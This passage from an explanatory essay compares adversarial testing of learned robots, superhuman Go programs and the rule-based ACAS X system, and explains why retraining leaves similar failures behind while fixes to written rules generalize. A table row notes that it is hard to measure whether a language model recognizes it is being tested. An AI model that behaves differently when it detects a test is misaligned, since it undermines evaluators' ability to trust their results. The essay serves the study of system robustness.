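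| Language models | Context length | A judge's verdict | Hard to measure if the model recognizes tests |

Learned robots are the useful case because they combine physics and learning. Dawson and colleagues' result looks much better than the Go results, but their failures came from a fixed distribution of surroundings, while the Go programs faced opponents trained specifically to beat them. Physics doesn't seem to protect learned robots from such opponents. Tseng and colleagues cite earlier work by Gleave and others in which trained opponents exploited weaknesses in the learned behavior of simulated humanoids. Those humanoids were not very capable, however, which is why the researchers turned to superhuman Go programs.

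Engineers can sometimes prove that ordinary software is free of a particular fault, even though no physics constrains it, because its rules are written down. ACAS X also has written rules, so a correction to the coordination flaw that guided search found applies to every encounter with three aircraft, including those that nobody simulated. Developers can't directly edit how KataGo's network handles loops, so they can only train it on more examples and hope that it generalizes from them.

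Learning therefore seems to be the main reason that repairs leave similar failures behind, at least when an opponent keeps searching for them. Missing physics causes a separate problem, because testers of a language model can't calculate from speed and acceleration that some failures are ruled out without a test, as testers of a robot can whatever its network has learned.
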